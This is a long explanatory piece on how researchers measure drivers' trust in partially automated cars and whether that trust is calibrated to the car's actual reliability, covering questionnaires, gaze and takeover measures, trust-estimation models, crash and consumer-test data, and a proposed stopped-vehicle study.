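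Some items in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey ask about dishonesty, which is easier to judge in a person than in a car. A driver may struggle to say whether adaptive cruise control "behaves in an underhanded manner", and she can see no deception in it while still expecting it to miss a stopped lorry. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested whether the scale itself skews people's answers. They found a bias towards positive ratings, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

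Twelve statements are too many to answer repeatedly during a drive. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore offers a short form with three, on whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.97 for the short form and 0.95 for the full scale. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is roughly:

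α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The average correlation between items is therefore about 0.92 in the short form and 0.61 in the full scale, so the three items in the short form are nearly the same question. This makes the short form consistent, but the answers may still reflect something other than trust, such as a general liking for the system.

Körber's scale (2019) covers more topics with its 19 statements, all listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Two express trust almost directly: "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". Others concern competence ("The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly"), understanding ("The system state was always clear to me"), the manufacturer ("The developers are trustworthy") and familiarity ("I already know similar systems").

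These topics help explain why someone trusts a car, but an average of all 19 answers mixes trust with its possible causes. A driver who buys a second car with ACC could score higher simply because she now knows similar systems. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each topic separately. In the HRI Scale Database, which rates how carefully researchers develop their questionnaires, Körber's scale meets eight of 13 guidelines. It falls short partly because too few people tested the original items and because Körber added two items after the main analysis.

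### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Averaging the responses to all 12 statements of the Jian scale makes sense only if distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is, because the average ratings that words received for trust and for distrust in machines had a correlation of −0.95. This correlation shows that a word close in meaning to trust, such as "loyalty", is far in meaning from distrust. It doesn't show how people's attitudes are related, so a driver could still feel some trust and some distrust towards the same car.

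Later studies of people's answers have tended to find two dimensions. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A one-dimensional model fitted the ratings poorly, while one that separated trust from distrust fitted acceptably. The two experiments with written descriptions in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also produced two related factors.

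Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are different attitudes. They cite theories in which trust is calm and encourages people to take risks, while distrust is more emotional and leads them to protect themselves. They also cite brain imaging that links trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

Walker and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that people respond differently to positive and negative wording, whatever the topic. On the Jian scale, all the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, so researchers can't tell from the answers which explanation is right. Adding a statement such as "The system is not reliable" would help, because it denies trust without expressing suspicion. If people answered it much as they answer "The system is deceptive", wording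 would be the likelier explanation. If their answers were the reverse of those to "The system is reliable", distrust would look like a separate attitude.

The dispute matters for partial automation, where a driver should perhaps be both confident and wary. Suppose one driver averages 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements, and another averages 5 and 3.6. After the distrust scores are reversed, both drivers get 4.75 overall. The first driver is both more confident in her car and warier of it, but a researcher who reports only the overall score would miss this. Researchers can easily report both averages, even if the dispute isn't settled.

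### Trust in a particular situation

A general rating also averages over situations. In the Dutch study of Level 2 cars, drivers' trust rose for following traffic but fell for motorway curves. The average of the two ratings fell only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7 out of 5, which hides most of what the drivers learned. According to *Trust in what?* (2021), even everyday traffic situations affect trust, depending on how risky and difficult they seem and whether the car does what its user expects.

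The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures how far people trust the car in a particular situation. Holthausen (2020) tested it in two studies, reported in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*. In the first, participants watched videos of automated driving, and their scores after a near failure differed from their scores after uneventful clips. In the second, participants drove a simulator with lane keeping alone and then with adaptive cruise control added. Both studies supported treating trust in a situation as distinct from general trust in automation.

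The scale can show which situations a driver trusts the car in, but only those that researchers think to include. A driver who has never encountered a stopped vehicle on a fast road can only imagine how much she would trust the car there.

Timing matters for the same reason. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers to rate their trust repeatedly during each drive. A single questionnaire at the end would have missed the temporary fall in trust among drivers whose car failed early. But each rating interrupts the drive and may remind people to be careful. Some researchers reduce the interruption by asking only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last answer.

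### Glances, takeovers and use

Behavioural measures don't require drivers to describe their own attitudes, and researchers can often record them without interrupting the drive. But every behaviour has possible causes other than trust.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely checking the road | High trust | A phone, boredom, tiredness |
| Taking over late | High trust | Inattention, uncertainty about what to do |
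| Leaving the system on | High trust | High workload, too little time to switch it off |
| Switching the system off | Low trust | Confidence in one's own driving, a wish to drive |

Glances at the road are among the most direct of these measures. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) compared how often people monitored an automated car with how much they said they trusted it. Walker and colleagues describe the relationship between the two as strong. Unlike a questionnaire, an eye tracker can record these glances second by second.

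An eye tracker can't record what a driver expects to happen. On the Swedish test track, all the drivers who crashed later reported high trust, yet nearly all of them were looking at the road in the last two seconds before the crash. Their gaze in those seconds alone would have suggested that they distrusted the automation.

Response times are even harder to interpret, because researchers usually take a delay in taking over as a sign that the driver trusted the car to cope, but a delay in accepting a lane change the car proposes as a sign that she doubted it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the evidence linking trust to response time as mixed and notes that some researchers recommend caution with this measure.

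Whether a driver uses the system is easy to record and matters for safety, but it depends on more than trust. Busy people may leave automation on because they have no attention to spare, while people who see a high risk tend to rely more on themselves. Both effects could occur in heavy rain, which makes driving harder and more dangerous. So if a driver leaves adaptive cruise control (ACC) on in the rain, a researcher can't tell whether the driver trusts it or is too busy to switch it off.

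In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand. A driver who rates her trust in lane centring at 6 out of 7 and her confidence in her own steering at 7 would then steer herself, while one who rates them at 4 and 3 would use the system. A researcher who looked only at usage would wrongly conclude that the second driver trusts the system more. Asking drivers to rate both their trust and their self-confidence can correct this mistake.

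### Skin conductance and brain activity

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the skin can detect arousal. If drivers who distrust the car are tense, their skin conductance should rise as the car approaches a hazard. Hergeth and colleagues took no physiological measurements, so Walker and others later recorded skin conductance and related it to where drivers looked.

Skin conductance can be recorded continuously and is hard to fake, but it measures arousal, which needn't come from distrust. A near miss, a difficult conversation or an enjoyable bend could also cause it. Similarly, a driver may be calm because she trusts the car or because she knows she is in a simulator. Combining skin conductance with glance data can rule out some explanations. A tense driver who keeps checking the road may distrust the car, but if she is looking at her phone, her tension may come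 from something she has read there.

Researchers can also measure brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through the scalp, or with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood oxygen. These methods might one day measure trust without asking people about it, but as of 2021 researchers had rarely used them to study trust in automation, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Researchers also have to validate brain signals against another measure of trust, and if that measure is a questionnaire, the brain signals will share its weaknesses.

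### How well do the measures agree?

Self-reports of trust agree most closely with other self-reports. In a second experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, systems including a self-driving car were described as having high or low integrity. The described integrity and people's age, gender, education and general tendency to trust together explained between 30% and 55% of the variation in their intention to use the system. Adding their score on the Jian scale raised this to over 70%.

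These figures probably overstate how well the scale would predict behaviour. The same people rated trust and intention minutes apart, on similar seven-point scales, for a system they had only read about, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would do so on both. DeGuzman and Donmez found a much weaker link between trust and how willing people said they were to do other things at the wheel.

Agreement between ratings and behaviour is less consistent. Hergeth and colleagues found that ratings were strongly related to glances. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, however, cites a 2001 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues as showing that self-reports and behaviour both respond to changes in a system's reliability but don't match each other well. In the study by Russell and colleagues, behaviour changed after the surprise event but ratings did not.

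Some of this disagreement is due to random error. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, where 1 means no random error, the correlation that researchers observe is on average:

*r* (observed) = *r* (true) × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.95 and a count of glances during a short drive has a reliability of 0.5. Even if trust alone determined how often people looked at the road, the observed correlation would be only about 0.69 in magnitude. Longer recordings would help.

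Longer recordings wouldn't remove the rest of the disagreement, because trust and reliance are different things. A perfect correlation between them would be suspicious, since it would mean that workload, habit and confidence in one's own driving had no effect on reliance. Walker and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires and eye tracking.

### When nothing is at stake

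Trust is usually defined as requiring vulnerability, but a crash in a simulator doesn't hurt anyone. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers on trust in AI, including automated vehicles, and found that the experiments did not fully incorporate the elements of trust, including vulnerability, so some may have measured something other than trust.

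Researchers often use money to create a risk. In a recent simulator experiment at Purdue University, drivers expected a $5 bonus for finishing without an accident or traffic violation. A driver who thinks that watching the scenery carries a 1% risk of a crash would expect to lose only five cents on average by doing it. On a real road, a 1% risk of a crash would be frightening. She may therefore rely heavily on the simulated car without trusting it much, and would behave quite differently in her own car.

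Moving the experiment to a real road only partly solves this, because participants may trust the researchers to keep them safe, as some may have done in the Super Cruise study by Singer and Jenness. Observing owners in their own cars avoids the problem, but researchers then can't choose which hazards the owners meet.

### Estimating trust during a drive

A car that could measure its driver's trust could adapt to it, for example by giving an over-trusting driver more time to take over. Repeatedly questioning the driver isn't practical, so several groups have tried to estimate trust from other data. In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues estimated it from eye tracking, how long drivers used the system, and events such as false alarms.

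Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a simple model to each of 16 drivers in the Purdue simulator. The drivers supervised a Level 3 car in a town with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off. At some stops, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The model updates trust every second:

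*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

Here *T*(*k*) is trust at second *k*, and *d*(*k*) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The value of *a* determines how slowly trust changes. If *a* were 0.99, half the effect of a disturbance would remain after about 69 seconds. Perceived risk and workload follow similar equations. The model predicts that the automation will be on if trust or workload is above the driver's personal threshold, or perceived risk is below it.

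The model matched whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. This overstates how well the model performed, because for three of those 13 it predicted no change. If a driver leaves the automation on for 90% of a trip, a model that always predicts "on" will be 90% accurate.

As a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain checked whether the model could predict new data. For the seven drivers whom the model fitted well, they estimated its parameters from the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 100%, with four drivers above 80%. Typical errors in all three ratings were within 10 points out of 100 for only one driver. One reason is that some drivers' ratings hardly changed in the first half, which left little variation for estimating the parameters.

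Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, used the same simulator with 20 drivers. Their new method estimates trust as a range rather than a single value. The range contains the values that fit the driver's earlier ratings, the driver's use of the automation and the road conditions, and it narrows as new data arrive.

Five drivers were excluded, three because they had never switched the automation on or off in the first part of the drive and two because they had crashed. For 11 of the rest, the estimates were consistent with at least 75% of later ratings. But the estimates were ranges, and a wide range is more likely to include the later rating. Two of the four drivers with 100% consistency had estimates that covered, on average, more than a third of all possible values. For another of the four, the estimates covered only 0.4%, which is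 a much better result.

They also predicted, some seconds ahead, whether the automation would be on. The table gives the average AUC, which here measures how well each method distinguishes moments when the automation was on from moments when it was off (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Seconds ahead | Model without new data | Standard probabilistic method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
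| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The new method did best on average at every interval, but it beat the standard method by 0.02 to 0.06, while the standard deviation across drivers was about 0.2. With so few drivers, the ranking could change in a larger study.

Both papers check their models' estimates against drivers' own ratings and use of the automation, which are also the data the models learn from. These tests therefore show how well a model can predict what a driver will say or do, but not whether her ratings reflect her trust. The 2025 experiment also recorded heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, but the paper doesn't analyse them. These measurements could reduce the need for ratings, which drivers can't keep giving on the road.

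The simulated automation never failed, although the drivers didn't know this. A driver who trusted it completely was right to expect it to finish the route, so the experiment can't show whether a high trust estimate would identify a driver about to rely on automation in a situation it can't handle.

### What a high score means

A high score on a good questionnaire means high trust. High scores on behavioural measures show high reliance, and probably high trust if the researchers have ruled out other causes. None of these scores shows over-trust, because none of them measures what the car can do.

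*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, surveyed drivers and found that they rated their trust in the car to maintain its speed and distance at 4.41 out of 5 on average. This high rating may be about right, because partial automation maintains speed and distance well in most traffic. The same rating for trust in the car to brake from 110 km/h and stop behind a stationary vehicle would be worrying in many cars.

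Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, used a general questionnaire on trust in technology to set something like a cut-off for excessive trust. They asked 938 people about facial recognition by police or biometric payments, and matched the scores to descriptions such as "I mostly trust it". They treat the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a sign of possible over-trust. Few systems deserve complete trust, so this answer is a sensible reason to look more closely. However, they based this interpretation on theory and did not compare people's answers with how well the systems worked.

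A cut-off for trust scores could easily mislead in a car. Suppose two drivers both rate their trust in ACC to brake for a stopped vehicle at 6 out of 7. One driver's ACC does so reliably at motorway speeds, while the other's does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 30 km/h. Only the second driver over-trusts her car, but a cut-off would classify both drivers the same way.

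## How can anyone tell whether trust is appropriate?

Judging whether trust is appropriate requires measuring both trust and trustworthiness in the same situation and on the same scale. Many studies measure only trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still uses a single overall self-report of trust, although calibration is a relationship between trust and capability.

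*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes software for studying trust while people use an AI system, sets out the full comparison. At each moment *t*, the software subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, *M*, from an estimate of the person's trust, *H*:

Δ(*t*) = *H*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)

Trust counts as over-trust if it exceeds trustworthiness by more than some threshold *τ*, as under-trust if it falls short by more than *τ*, and as calibrated otherwise. The designer chooses *τ*, and a lower value suits riskier uses. If trust is 0.8 and trustworthiness is 0.6, the person over-trusts the system when *τ* is 0.1 but is calibrated when *τ* is 0.3.

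The subtraction makes sense only if 0.8 means the same thing for both quantities. Suppose a driver averages 5.6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, which is 80% of the maximum, and her adaptive cruise control (ACC) stops for 80% of stationary vehicles. The two percentages have no common scale. Even the conversion of her score to a percentage is arbitrary, because if the questionnaire's lowest score is 1, 5.6 is only 77% of the way up the scale.

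Researchers can get around this problem by asking the driver how many of 100 stopped vehicles like this one the car would stop for without her help. Her answer is in the same unit as a test result. However, it measures a belief rather than the attitude that researchers call trust. That limitation is acceptable for stopped vehicles, because specific expectations seem to predict drivers' responses to them better than general trust does.

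### Resolution and specificity

A driver's trust can match a car's reliability on average but be badly wrong in particular situations. Lee and See therefore use two terms besides calibration. One is resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a car's reliability ranges from 10% to 95% across situations but a driver's trust ranges only from 70% to 80%, her trust has poor resolution.

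Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity can trust her car's ACC while doubting its lane centring. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it falls when heavy rain makes the car less capable and recovers when the rain stops. With low temporal specificity, it reflects only the car's long-term record.

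Suppose ACC stops for 95% of the vehicles it meets in a queue but for only 5% of stationary vehicles on a fast road. A driver who expects 50% in both situations has an average error of zero, because her estimate is 45 points too low in the queue and 45 points too high on the fast road. Another driver expects 100% in the queue and 30% on the fast road. Her average error is larger, at +15 points, but she correctly expects ACC to be much less reliable on the fast road.

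Lee and See also cite experiments in which some people's trust changed a lot with the automation's capability while other people's hardly changed. A group average can therefore suggest moderate resolution when some drivers' resolution is high and others' is almost zero.

### Comparing ratings and correlating them

Researchers don't agree on which two quantities should match for trust to be appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as the relation between people's reliance on a system and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it as the match between trust and capability. A driver who trusts a poor system but always brakes for herself would be well calibrated by the first definition and badly calibrated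 by the second.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) examines how researchers measure calibration. It covers 96 papers, selected from more than 1,000, that assessed people's trust and also specified how capable the system was. It excludes, for example, experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing the system's ability. All the included experiments took place online or in a laboratory, where researchers can usually set the system's reliability themselves.

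Most commonly, researchers compared people's ratings of more and less reliable systems. If people gave the better system a higher rating, the researchers concluded that trust was calibrated. Others calculated the correlation between ratings and reliability. Both methods can give a perfect result when people over-trust every system, as in this invented example:

| System's actual reliability | Reliability people expect | Error |
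|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| 90% | 95% | +5 points |

People overestimate the systems' reliability by an average of 15 points, and the error is largest for the least reliable system, where it is most likely to do harm. Comparing ratings would still make their trust look well calibrated, because they rank the systems correctly. The correlation between expected and actual reliability is also 1, because each expected figure is exactly 65 plus a third of the actual one.

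A correlation stays the same if every rating rises or falls by the same amount, so it can't distinguish over-trust from under-trust. Expectations of 40%, 55% and 70% would also give a correlation of 1, although people would be underestimating every system by 20 points.

The slope of the line is more informative. In the example it is one third, so 30 extra points of reliability raise people's expectations by only 10 points, which is poor resolution. Reporting the slope and the error for each system would reveal both problems. The average error alone isn't enough, since positive and negative errors can cancel out.

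Wischnewski and colleagues criticise comparisons between systems because they show only whether people trust one system more than another. They consider correlations between trust and reliability an improvement, but they quote a warning that people whose trust responds strongly to changes in reliability may be overreacting. This warning suggests that the improvement is small. They also doubt that trust can be compared directly with capability, because the two lie on different underlying scales. Asking people to estimate a frequency avoids this difficulty, but it measures what they expect rather than how much they trust the system.

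The Warwick experiment with passengers in a simulated Level 4 car is one of the studies that compared ratings. After the explanation, passengers still rated the better car slightly higher, but the ratings don't show whether they trusted the worse one too much.

### Measuring departure from ideal behaviour

Eighteen of the 96 papers measured how far people's behaviour departed from the ideal, rather than relying on ratings alone. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and others in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers knew the aid's reliability, so they could work out how many images it was best to delegate. Delegating 18 images could then count as over-trust, for example, and delegating only 10 as under-trust.

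This method can distinguish too much reliance from too little, but only if researchers know the ideal level of reliance. Jensen and colleagues knew it because they had set both the aid's reliability and the rewards. No one sets the rewards for a driver approaching a stopped vehicle, so researchers have to work out when she should have taken over from the automation.

In simple cases, stopping distances can show whether trust is appropriate. From 100 km/h, ACC needs about 77 metres to stop at the braking rate that Euro NCAP credits, while a driver who brakes hard on a dry road, at perhaps 8 m/s², needs about 48 metres. The car covers the 29-metre difference in about one second, so a driver who waits to see whether ACC will brake has only that long to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal. Few people can do this reliably, so the driver should brake earlier even if the car would probably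 have stopped.

A driver may brake too late for reasons other than trust. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which a higher workload led to more reliance.

The method also suits decision aids better than self-driving cars. People can accept or reject a decision aid's suggestions one at a time, which produces many observations per person. Wischnewski and colleagues think researchers studying a self-driving car can at most observe when people take over. In an experiment on rare hazards, that may mean one useful observation per driver.

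### How reliable is the car?

Outside the laboratory, the car's reliability is usually harder to find out than the driver's trust. It also isn't a single number. Suppose a car handles 99.9% of ordinary traffic situations but only 10% of stopped vehicles on fast roads, and that one situation in 10,000 involves such a vehicle. Its overall reliability is:

0.9999 × 99.9% + 0.0001 × 10% ≈ 99.89%

A driver who thinks her car is 99.9% reliable is almost exactly right overall, but if she applies that figure to encounters with stopped vehicles, she overestimates its reliability by about 90 percentage points.

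Demonstrating very high reliability also takes many tests. If a car passes *n* tests in a row, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. A car that passes ten tests out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time. Showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 tests would take about 30,000 consecutive passes.

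A software update can then make the results out of date. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust requires a stable reference point and some way of knowing whether the system was correct. They mainly discuss advice on open-ended decisions, such as which path a hiker should take in a storm, and accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Braking for a stopped vehicle is well defined, because the car either hits the vehicle or doesn't. But the reference point may not be stable, because an update can suddenly change how the car brakes.

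### What official crash reports can supply

The main official source in the United States is the crash data that manufacturers must send to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Public files from its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cover crashes up to 15 May 2026. These reports can alert NHTSA to a possible defect, but they don't give a failure rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how many equipped cars are in use or how far those cars have travelled.

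Important details can also be missing, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A researcher would need all of these to connect a crash with a particular limit in particular software. Since June 2025 the rules have also covered fewer Level 2 crashes. According to Consumer Reports, a crash no longer qualifies just because the car needed towing. It qualifies only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

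In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked the regulator to require standardised monthly mileage by location, keep one up-to-date record per crash and allow fewer redactions. IIHS had to filter the present data heavily for its own study of Level 4 vehicles. It excluded 25% of the records it investigated because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes because they were less severe than those people usually report to the police, which left about a sixth of the records.

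Judging over-trust requires knowing how reliable the car is without the driver's help. Crash rates wouldn't show this for a Level 2 car even with complete mileage figures, because drivers prevent some of the crashes it would otherwise have. If the car fails dangerously with probability *p* per trip and the driver averts a share *a* of the resulting crashes, the crash rate per trip is *p*(1 − *a*). Suppose one model fails dangerously once in 10,000 trips and its drivers avert 70% of the crashes. Another fails three times as often, but its drivers avert 90%. Both have three crashes per 100,000 trips.

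### What consumer tests can supply

Testers can record failures that don't end in a crash, which brings them closer to the right quantity. In its heavy-traffic test of five cars, AAA (2025) recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) breaks down the 533 events, in 451 of which the tester intervened:

| Event | Number | Tester intervened |
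|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in | 199 | 179 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 |
| Failure to set off again after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| ACC or lane centring switched off | 57 | 55 |
| Too little braking | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |

These figures would help correct a driver's belief that such a car can manage a traffic jam alone, but they are rates per mile, not chances of failure. Calculating how reliably the cars handle cut-ins requires the total number of cut-ins, not only the 199 they handled badly. Performance in heavy traffic is also little guide to how the cars handle stopped vehicles on fast roads.

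In an AAA test reported by Fortune (2020), cars from five manufacturers had a problem about every eight miles over 4,000 miles of driving. When AAA put a simulated broken-down vehicle in their path, the cars hit it about two-thirds of the time. The test is too old to describe current cars, but it shows why a driver can't work out the chance of hitting a stopped vehicle from the number of problems per mile.

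Euro NCAP tests how adaptive cruise control (ACC) responds to stopped vehicles. According to Auto Express, the programme has to repeat each test within exact parameters to compare cars. The car drives in a fully marked lane, with ACC initially set to its closest following distance. The results are good evidence of how a car responds under those conditions, but the same car might do better with a larger gap, or worse at night in the rain.

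Euro NCAP's overall grades for assisted driving are less useful for judging trust, because nobody can work out a system's failure rate from them. The *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) bases one part of the grade on the lower of two scores, one for how well the car assists the driver and one for how well it keeps her engaged. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement therefore gets 60, the same as a car that scores 60 for both. This gives carmakers a good reason to improve supervision along with performance. The engagement score also includes ten points for the system's name, which should contain a word such as "assist".

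### When is supervision worth its cost?

Even if a driver knew exactly how reliable her car was, she couldn't tell from that alone whether she could safely look away. The answer also depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely she would be to prevent a crash.

Let *p* be the chance that, on a given trip, the car fails in a way that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Let *C* be the cost of the crash, *a* the chance that a supervising driver averts it, and *s* the cost of supervising for the whole trip, in effort and boredom. (If a driver who looks away would still avert some crashes, *a* is the difference that supervising makes.) Supervision saves an expected *p* × *C* × *a*, so it is worthwhile when:

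*pCa* > *s*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, *C* is 1,000,000, *a* is 0.7 and *s* is 10, the expected benefit of supervision is 70 and its burden is 10. The driver should therefore watch the road, even though she is right that her car is 99.99% reliable.

These numbers are illustrative, though 0.7 is realistic for at least one hazard. In the Swedish test-track experiments in which the car did not respond, 55 of the 76 drivers (72%) avoided the object. Supervision would still be worthwhile if any one of *p*, *C* and *a* were up to seven times smaller.

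The break-even failure rate is *s*/(*Ca*), or 1 in 70,000 trips, a reliability of about 99.9986%. No driver could distinguish this from 99.99% by experience. To be 95% confident that her car fails less than once in 70,000 trips, she would need about 210,000 trips without a failure, or roughly 400 years of commuting.

A driver may also disregard the 90% of *C* that falls on other people, put the saving at 7, and conclude that watching the road isn't worth the trouble. Boredom could have a similar effect by making her a worse supervisor. If *a* fell to 0.1, supervision would save 10, exactly offsetting the trouble. The trip still wouldn't be safe, because the car would fail as often as before and she would prevent few of the crashes.

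The rule that a Level 2 driver must always supervise doesn't depend on any of these quantities, whereas the calculation would justify looking away if the car were reliable enough. The fixed rule is easier to defend in practice, because drivers don't know *p*, and because *p* can rise within seconds when the car ahead changes lanes. A driver who has stopped watching won't see the lane change. The rule's drawback is that drivers must supervise an excellent system as much as a poor one.

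The rule also lets researchers identify one kind of inappropriate reliance without knowing how reliable the car is. A driver who reads a message while using Level 2 automation is relying on it too much, whatever she believes about it.

A driver can also judge the car accurately but overestimate her own readiness to take over. In the formula, her estimate of *p* is accurate but her estimate of *a* is too high. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* distinguishes trust from readiness, noting that a person can willingly delegate while being unable to resume control. If a driver glances at her phone because she is sure she would look up in time, a trust questionnaire may not detect her error.

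Benk and Sokol would object to treating this calculation as a general standard. They argue that a framework by Guo and others (2024), which uses decision theory to define ideal reliance on AI, works only when the decision problem is already settled. People may disagree about the value of *C* or *s*, but a researcher who calls someone's reliance inappropriate has already made some judgement about these values, and the formula makes that judgement explicit.

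### Assessment or measurement?

Walker and colleagues doubt that calibration should be a measurement. They write that calibration is in theory the objective measurement of the balance between trust and the automation's capabilities, but in practice an assessment of that balance. They argue that assessment reveals more than measurement about how, why and when people use automation. Researchers can assess calibration without a score. For example, a driver who prepares to take over when she expects a takeover request might count as well calibrated, while one who distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law is poorly calibrated.

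A calibration gap of 20 points doesn't show whether the driver misread the manual, believed an advertisement or generalised from a hundred quiet commutes. Walker and colleagues want calibration to also take account of whether drivers feel able to regain control and cope with an error. The same gap matters less if the driver can do this.

However, researchers can't compare calibration across studies if nobody has measured it. If one team considers the drivers of a 2018 car well calibrated and another considers the drivers of a 2026 car poorly calibrated, the difference may come from the drivers, the cars or the researchers' judgment. Researchers can disagree even about the same drivers, such as those in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment whose trust soon returned after the car swerved. The example of the car that drives safely has the same weakness, because a car can drive safely for months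 and still fail to respond to a stopped vehicle.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Walker and colleagues themselves complain that many trust measures lack objectivity, reliability and validity. They also want every calibration study to report how it measured trust relative to the automation's performance, whether and how it linked trust to reliance, how it accounted for experience and perceived control, and how it defined the situations. A study that did all this would contain most of what a measurement needs. Measurement seems feasible for a narrow, repeatable event, such as meeting a stopped vehicle, but some judgement is unavoidable for driving as a whole because nobody can list every situation or say how often each one occurs.

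### A study of the stopped vehicle

A good study would first measure how the car performs. The researchers would choose one model with one software version and precisely define a few situations. They would run each situation 100 times on a test track, using a soft target and no intervention. That many runs gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious misunderstanding.

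They would then recruit about 200 owners of the same model with the same software, preferably not from enthusiasts' forums. Each owner would watch a video of every situation, filmed from the driver's seat and cut off before the outcome, and estimate how many times out of 100 the car would stop before hitting the vehicle if the owner did nothing. Mixing in clips of other situations would make the stopped vehicles less conspicuous. If owners' answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for each situation would be accurate to within about four points.

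The question and the track test must define success in the same way. Euro NCAP scores ACC without emergency braking, but a driver cares whether the car stops, whichever system applies the brakes. The researchers would therefore count any stop before contact as a success. They would also set the threshold for over-trust in advance, say a gap of 20 points, so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

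The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Situation | Car stopped, out of 100 runs | Owners' average expectation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car to a standstill at 50 km/h | 98 | 95 | −3 |
| Stationary car in plain view at 50 km/h | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Stationary car in plain view at 100 km/h | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Lead car swerves to reveal a stationary car at 90 km/h | 15 | 75 | +60 |

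Owners in this example ranked the situations correctly, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.91, so both of the usual methods would suggest good calibration. But the gaps show that owners are about right at 50 km/h and expect far too much at higher speeds. The slope is about 0.2, so their expectations fall by only two points for every ten-point fall in reliability. The researchers should also report how many owners exceed the threshold in each situation, because an average of 75 could come from general optimism or from a mix of 100s and 20s.

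Each owner would also complete a general trust questionnaire and estimate how often she could avoid the vehicle herself. The questionnaire would show whether owners' general attitude of trust follows these expectations. The estimates would identify drivers who are realistic about the car but overconfident about their own ability to take over.

Behaviour should be measured in a separate stage, because a wrong expectation doesn't always lead to a late response. Several weeks later, the owners would drive a simulator programmed to brake as the real car did on the track. The researchers would record how far from the stopped vehicle each driver began to brake, and compare this with the last point at which hard braking would still have prevented a collision. They would also record gaze and workload, and include a group driving manually. Another group of owners should drive the simulator without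 having answered the earlier questions, since those questions might make people more cautious.

After the next major software update, the researchers would repeat the track tests and ask a new sample of owners the same questions. If the car had improved but expectations had not changed, the gap would shrink even though drivers had learned nothing. Another team could test a different car in the same situations and compare the two cars' gaps directly, in percentage points.

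## Does the same happen with other automated systems?

People also rely too much on automation at sea and in hospitals, even when they are experienced professionals. Decision aids are easier to study than cars because researchers can choose which pieces of advice will be wrong. It is less clear how much of this evidence applies to a driver with three seconds to brake.

### The Royal Majesty

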